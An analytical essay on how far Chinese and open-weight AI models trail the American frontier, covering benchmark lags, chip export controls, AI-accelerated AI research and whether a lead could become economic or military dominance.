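CAISI scores models on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer Chinese model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

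In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models only on cyberattacks. It gave them 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, which requires a long series of steps without help. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on the short tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on the networks.

| Measured by | Follower and leader | Lag |
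|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
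| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, but cautioned that followers might not repeat the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months in its earlier study to four. The gap may also widen whenever a leader finds something new, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and narrow again as followers work out how it was done. If so, a single measurement would depend heavily on its timing.

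A model that is half a year behind can still do a great deal. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. If a capability is dangerous above some fixed level, only the leader has it until the followers reach that level, which takes as long as the lag.

### Open-weight models and countries

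The four-month figure measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, though people often quote it as China's lag behind the United States. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, and some American models are open-weight, including Google's Gemma 4. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would grow without any change in China's ability. This could happen, since Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

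The open-weight lag is a good guide to how soon a capability becomes available to everybody, including small countries and criminals. It is a weaker guide to what a particular state can build or how many copies it can run. A country with a thousand chips and a country with a million can both download Kimi K3, but only the country with a million can use it across its whole economy.

### Why tests can flatter followers

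V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on tests that CAISI chose before seeing the results. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

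Such differences probably have several causes. Developers choose which results to publish. Public test questions end up in training data, and a company can train its model specifically for a well-known test. Easy tests also hide differences between the best models. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, V4 Pro scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99, which leaves little room to show how much better one of them is.

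The last point helps explain why Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. A lead of a few percent on an easy test can hide a lead of many months on a hard one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads vanish within months, citing an earlier edition of the index in which the gap fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Those figures came from a website where people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer, and most people don't ask questions that are hard for a frontier model.

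Kimi K3 compares much better with American models on the benchmarks its developer, Moonshot, published than in a government test of hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of those benchmarks and found Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British and American governments asked the model to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may be part of the reason. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests,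 so they would provide fewer examples to copy. But Kimi K3 may simply be a good model that is weak at hacking.

Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that they do so by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges, however, that the companies that host open models may run them badly and make them look worse. CAISI ran the DeepSeek model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's eight-month figure. The measurements also leave out unreleased models, so a leader that keeps its best system in-house for half a year is further ahead than any of these figures show.

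### The arithmetic of catching up

Better algorithms let the same chips do more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement in efficiency each year.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and never gets any more. It can match today's frontier once its efficiency has improved tenfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, that takes

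t = log 10 / log e

years. With e = 3 the answer is about 2.1 years. Some estimates of progress are higher, and with e = 6 it is about 1.3 years. By then the leader will have moved on, having used the same improvements on ten times as many chips. So the formula gives the time to reach a fixed mark, and a follower that relies on efficiency alone never draws level.

Both answers are much longer than the measured lags, partly because followers do get more chips. If a follower's compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches today's frontier in about 12.5 months, which is still longer than the seven-month lag. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only about 3.6 times. Distillation and other copying could account for the difference, which would fit Epoch's guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold.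 Tests that overstate followers' abilities could also account for some of it, as could a smaller compute gap between the particular models compared.

A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Taking 15 as a round number, a lag of four months is worth

15 × 4/12 = 5 points,

roughly the distance from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If progress doubles in speed, perhaps because AI systems take over more of the research, the same four months are worth 10 points, a little more than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. To stay within 5 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

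A lag in months and a gap in points can give different impressions of the same race because the frontier moves in jumps. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months and by an average of 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace.

### The shortage of chips

China's official total of 2,185 exaFLOPS would equal the peak output of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100s, a leading American AI chip of 2022, if the government was counting the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Many owners share that compute, while Epoch AI expects leading American developers to soon have individual data centres with millions of chips.

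China can't easily make up the difference at home. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Netherlands doesn't allow it to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps and spoil more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but even a much larger number would have been small compared with Nvidia's output of millions.

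China may eventually make its own extreme ultraviolet machines for producing chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It hadn't yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

### American export controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The rule depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia soon designed the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on. In October 2023 the government switched to a measure of computing power per unit of chip area and extended its licence rules to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, according to Mondaq's *Higher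 Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped how many chips most countries could buy. In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, though it kept the older controls and warned companies against using Huawei's chips. In December 2025 Mr Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers.

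Throughout this time, Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Three gigawatts was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

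A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, little more than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.

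The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until February 2027. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on how they apply it, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. It may also depend on diplomacy. Mr Trump and Mr Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and chip restrictions were still a source of friction, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

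### Whether the controls slow China down

Supporters of the chip controls can cite people at the Chinese AI companies the controls target. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Mr Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but he also had a point, because Huawei improves its products faster when China's best AI companies have to use them.

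China would probably have pursued self-reliance in chips even without US export controls. It set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. When the US government let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened chip in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Lifting the controls would probably not end China's push to build its own industry, though it would give Chinese developers more compute in the meantime.

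Both sides could be right about different periods. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and is much less sure about what comes after. If the controls halved a follower's compute, the earlier formula suggests a delay of about seven and a half months, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year and compute is otherwise fixed. That delay could matter a great deal if the decisive stage of AI development is close, but if that stage is 15 years away, the delay might not be worth strengthening China's chip industry.

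### What makes a technology hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy as they have grown more complex. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a revolutionary battleship, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. China took much longer to try to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Its J-20 entered service more than eleven years after the F-22, and at first had to use Russian engines. Much of the knowledge needed to build a modern fighter comes from the experience of engineers and suppliers who have worked on such aircraft for decades, so having blueprints wasn't enough.

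AI models are easier to copy than AI chips. A trained model is a file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original even if the thief doesn't understand it. Advanced chips, like jet engines, depend on thousands of suppliers and a great deal of knowledge that nobody has written down. This would explain why Chinese developers are months behind in models while the country's chipmakers are years behind. It also suggests that a lead in AI will last longer the more it depends on how much compute a country can use.

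Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation, and few navies ever mastered them. When an innovation is cheap but requires major reorganisation, newcomers can do better than established powers, which have more habits to unlearn.

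Horowitz's first test is cost, and only a very few rich countries can afford to build frontier models, while nearly every country can afford to use an open-weight one. The second test, organisational change, is less favourable to the leader. An army that has the best model but keeps its old procedures might get less out of it than a rival that has last year's model and is willing to reorganise.

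## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

Followers have stayed within months of the best AI models by copying ideas and sometimes whole models. But a leader has advantages that make its next advance easier, and if these outweigh the effect of copying, a small lead could become very large. Most of these advantages are familiar from other industries, but AI that does AI research is not, and the strong form of the single-winner forecast depends mainly on it.

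### Ordinary advantages of size

Training a model is a fixed cost, the same however many people use it. If two companies each spend $1 billion on a model, the one with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, and the one with 10 million has to recover $100. The bigger company can therefore charge less or put more into its next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so fewer companies can afford each new generation.

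A better model also brings in money for more chips, which help to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already at work within individual companies. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. A company whose lead impresses investors can therefore raise money for more chips before it makes a profit.

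The third advantage is data from customers, whose questions and corrections show a developer where its model fails. Search engines have improved this way for decades. Such data could favour the country that uses AI most widely, even if another country has the best model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it is worth, because developers also buy training data and build automated exercises for their models.

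These are ordinary economies of scale, and they tend to leave an industry with a few large firms. A government can pay to overcome them. Boeing and other American companies dominated the airliner market in 1970, when European governments backed the creation of Airbus. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing. A state that thinks its security depends on AI would probably be willing to subsidise its companies for as long.

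### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design an even better one, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but a product that takes over the research itself would be new. A country's supply of AI researchers would then depend on how many chips it had, and each improvement in the models would make all of those researchers better at once.

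An intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought certain, depends on how hard each further improvement is to find. If a model twice as capable searches twice as fast, but the next improvement is four times as hard to find, finding it takes twice as long and progress slows.

### Why the shape of growth matters

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, exactly half a year later. If capability triples every year, the leader's capability is always about 1.7 times the follower's. Under any steady exponential growth, a fixed time lag gives a fixed ratio. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio shrinks. If capability rises by one unit a year from zero, the leader has twice as much as the follower after one year, but only about 5 percent more after ten.

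When growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises. A simple formula for such growth is

capability = 1 / (T − t)

where *t* is the date and *T* is the date on which the formula would reach infinity. For the follower, half a year behind, it is 1 / (T + 0.5 − t).

| Time before T | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
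| 0.1 years (about 5 weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

If a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A leader that takes six months to go from a capability of 1 to 2 takes only three to go from 2 to 4.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so the formula has to fail before *T*. When it does, the follower is still only half a year behind. If the leader got stuck at 10, the follower would reach 10 six months later. Growth of this kind therefore gives the leader a very large advantage for a short time. To make it last, the leader would have to use those months to hold the follower back, perhaps by force, or to acquire something the follower couldn't copy.

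### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the research loop would have to be for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research**, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort.
- **The help that AI gives to research**, meaning how much research effort rises when models become more capable.
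- **The effect of better algorithms**, meaning how much more capable they make the models.

If the product is greater than 1, each turn of the loop brings more progress than the last. If it is less than 1, each turn brings less, so progress slows unless people keep adding staff and chips.

The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes the first quantity about 1. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

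The actual gain seems to be lower than 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, employees estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. At 15 percent a point, employees would have become more than nine times as productive.

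Even 9 percent is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but in an experiment it ran in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did.

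The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. It relies on the estimate that efficiency triples each year, which covers only the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process. With the tenfold figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but it could easily be wrong.

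### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. The index has levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

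The method's obvious weakness is that Claude, Anthropic's own product, graded its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

The share of tasks that AI leads also doesn't measure its share of progress, because the work that people still lead may include the most important decisions, such as which ideas to pursue. OpenAI reported that agents are handling harder research tasks and succeeding more often, but it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than those figures.

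A more useful measure is whether the models are improving faster than before. Anthropic has committed to stronger security by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic then let METR spend 11 weeks inside the company checking this, with access to staff and confidential test scores.

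On November 5, 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

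This doesn't quite contradict what Anthropic reported in August. If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, a little short of a doubling. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below a doubling. Still, METR's estimate makes it much harder to assume that the threshold is far off.

METR's finding should be treated with caution, partly because its estimate concerns abilities that are easy to test, and these may be the ones that AI research assistants improve most. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence for the role of AI from the public version. The company was about to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and investors like to hear that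 progress is accelerating. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because it brought the company closer to a threshold at which it had promised costly precautions.

*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that the 1.9 figure understates how much AI has sped up research. AI doesn't directly provide more chips or data, and research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so to double overall progress, AI must have made the research work far more than twice as fast. This is probably right, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because if a large increase in research produces only a modest increase in progress, the next turn of the loop will be weaker too.

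METR's finding also fits the estimate that the loop is not self-sustaining. Anthropic has been adding staff and chips throughout, and its pace could settle at 1.9 times the old one. Growth would then be exponential again, at a higher rate.

Even that could matter a great deal to a race. Suppose a follower starts half a year behind and the leader's pace rises to 1.9 times what it was. If the follower's pace doesn't change, after one year it will need another 1.4 years to reach the point the leader has reached by then. If the follower gets the same speed-up six months after the leader, the lag returns to half a year, but the gap in capability has nearly doubled. The outcome depends on how soon the follower's own models can do the same research and whether it has enough chips to run them.

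All this evidence comes from American companies, several of which seem to be speeding up at once. It doesn't show that the United States is pulling away from China, because nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese developer. More data might not settle the matter in time. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

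### What could hold the loop back

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen across many industries while the progress from each unit of effort had fallen. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up if enough people work in parallel and share what they learn. AI systems might be unusually good at this, since a developer can run thousands of copies and give them all the same notes.

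A loop can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. In one of the models by Cunningham and colleagues, overall efficiency *A* depends on two processes that are both necessary:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start at 2, overall efficiency is 1. If AI improves the second process a hundredfold and leaves the first alone, overall efficiency rises only to 1.98. This produces a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI begins to improve the first process too. There are already small signs of this limit. At Anthropic, according to The Decoder, human review of AI-written code has become the new bottleneck.

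Chips could be a more serious limit. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a developer can't benefit from them until it has more compute. Data centres take time to build, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

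A shortage of chips would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with fewer chips even more. It could therefore make the explosion less likely and still help the United States stay ahead of China. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic in the next year, but a year is too short to draw many conclusions about the longer race.

Finally, AI might become much better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or making code run faster. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. So a country with an enormous lead in algorithms could have a much smaller lead in manufacturing.

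### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If AI did transform factories as well, a country might become dominant through growth alone. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He assumes that AI and robots can replace all human labour. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would become faster than exponential. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

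Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own output. When the larger bloc has doubled its output, it has 67 percent of the total. It has 86 percent when it has grown tenfold and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the shares would have stayed at 60 and 40.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about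 70 percent.

Britain's example is not very encouraging for a country that hopes to be the one winner. By the usual estimates, Britain never produced much more than a tenth of world output, and other countries caught up by adopting its machines. An alliance is a more plausible winner, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Another obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to make ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would recover quickly. It could also separate from the others gradually, or get better terms by threatening to separate.

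He takes the copying of technology more seriously. Followers could copy the leader's models and reverse-engineer its robots, and the leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. An American AI system might teach a German factory to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

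To outgrow the world, the leader would therefore have to block many of its companies' profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort. He can imagine it happening after a coup by a small group, or if the United States and its allies extended their present chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether copying would prevent the leader from outgrowing the world, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force.

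Even a large lead might not last. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology, and other countries to catch up after that. He suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This is a long way from the present contest over chips, and it would work only if other countries let the leader take those resources.

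Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of factories and equipment would have to double its stock nine times to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, it would have to double its stock every month. In the original essay, Davidson expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI and thought the company would probably fail, but he later added that he found the idea more plausible.

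### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks when an early lead in AGI would become self-reinforcing. His model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in hardware (*h*). If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the first two gaps change as follows, with *a* and *b* for the rates at which each would close by itself:

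dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, for instance through data, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology encourages wider use. These equations have the same form as Richardson's arms-race equations, with a similar condition: if *a* and *b* are positive, the gaps close when *ab* is greater than *βρ*. With *a* = *b* = 0.2 and *β* = *ρ* = 0.1, *ab* is 0.04 and *βρ* is 0.01, so the leader's advantage fades. If *β* and *ρ* rise to 0.3, *βρ* becomes 0.09, which is greater than *ab*, and the advantage grows even though the follower keeps copying.

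Sytsma finds three ways for a lead to grow:

- **An intelligence explosion.** Better AI widens the technology gap by itself, which makes *a* negative.
- **A deployment flywheel.** Wider use improves the technology, which leads to wider use, as in the example above.
- **A hardware loop.** The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow it to use more AI and learn more from it.

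The second and third are versions of the ordinary advantages of data and revenue, so a lead could in principle become permanent without self-improving AI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at the end.

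These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the strength of technology's feedback on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, only 82 produced such a gap, and the hardware loop caused 80 of those. The simulations therefore suggest that the ordinary advantages of size rarely lead to extreme dominance, even when they are allowed to be very strong.

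Sytsma also assumes that a gap closes at the same proportional rate however large it gets, although a country that is far behind has more to copy. He notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but not grow without limit. He also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that the leader keeps control of it.

In a further set of simulations, the follower began to resist once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy combined controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. The other tried to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each one prevented, at medium strength:

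| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and supply chains | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Restricting access to markets | Less than 1 percent | 15 percent |

Acting earlier helped, but even a strong, early version of the first strategy prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the runs with an explosion. A follower would also need to control something the leader couldn't do without. The United States currently leads and is also the one restricting chips, though China refines most of the world's rare earths and has already limited their export.

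## Whether a lead in AI could become dominance over other states

A country can be a hundred times as rich as a rival and still not control it. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The AI race would leave one winner in the full sense only if the leader's systems gave it power over states determined not to obey.

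### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages that are together enough for world domination. He asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain such an advantage and then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination.

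Bostrom's answer depends on how far apart the leading projects are and how long the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts. In past technological races the gap was a few months to a few years, according to *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary by KatjaGrace (2014). *Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one days at most. In a fast takeoff, a project three months ahead would finish before the next one started, while a slow takeoff would give followers plenty of time to copy the leader. The moderate case is harder to predict, but if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

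Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Grace's summary, thinks this would be very unusual. New technologies normally spread, because their owners earn more by selling than by hoarding them. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced at the time.

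This is a better argument against a company taking over the world than against a superpower doing so. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so a threefold gain that no other country shared would be enough for it to match the rest of the world combined. States at war also have more reason than companies to keep technology to themselves. Christiano allows for this, but he expects wartime allies to share technology until a handful of factions remain, rather than one.

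### The steps from better AI to military dominance

A leader that wanted to dominate by military means would have to get through five steps:

1. Its AI becomes good enough at military research to do things that a follower's AI can't.
2. That research produces new weapons, or cyber tools that can disable an enemy's forces.
3. Factories make the weapons in large numbers, and the armed forces learn to use them.
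4. The leader finds a way to prevent nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating.
5. Its government is willing to use the advantage, or to threaten to in a way that others believe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would carry a country through the first four. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, while robot factories produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

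Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

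His claim that a lead of "mere months" could be enough depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, and his own figures show why. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the technology gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A lead of seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models, would be worth only about six years. For seven months to be worth 25 years, military technology would have to advance more than 40 times as fast as normal.

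The time needed to produce weapons also makes dominance harder to achieve. If two countries both need three years to turn a new design into a working force, a seven-month lead in AI becomes a seven-month lead in weapons, and the follower has three years to watch the leader build its factories. If the follower is China, it might even finish first, because its factories produce considerably more than America's. The political scientist James Fearon suspects that the most important military gains from AGI will go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. Cyber tools largely avoid this problem because copying software costs almost nothing, so Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of months relies heavily on hacking.

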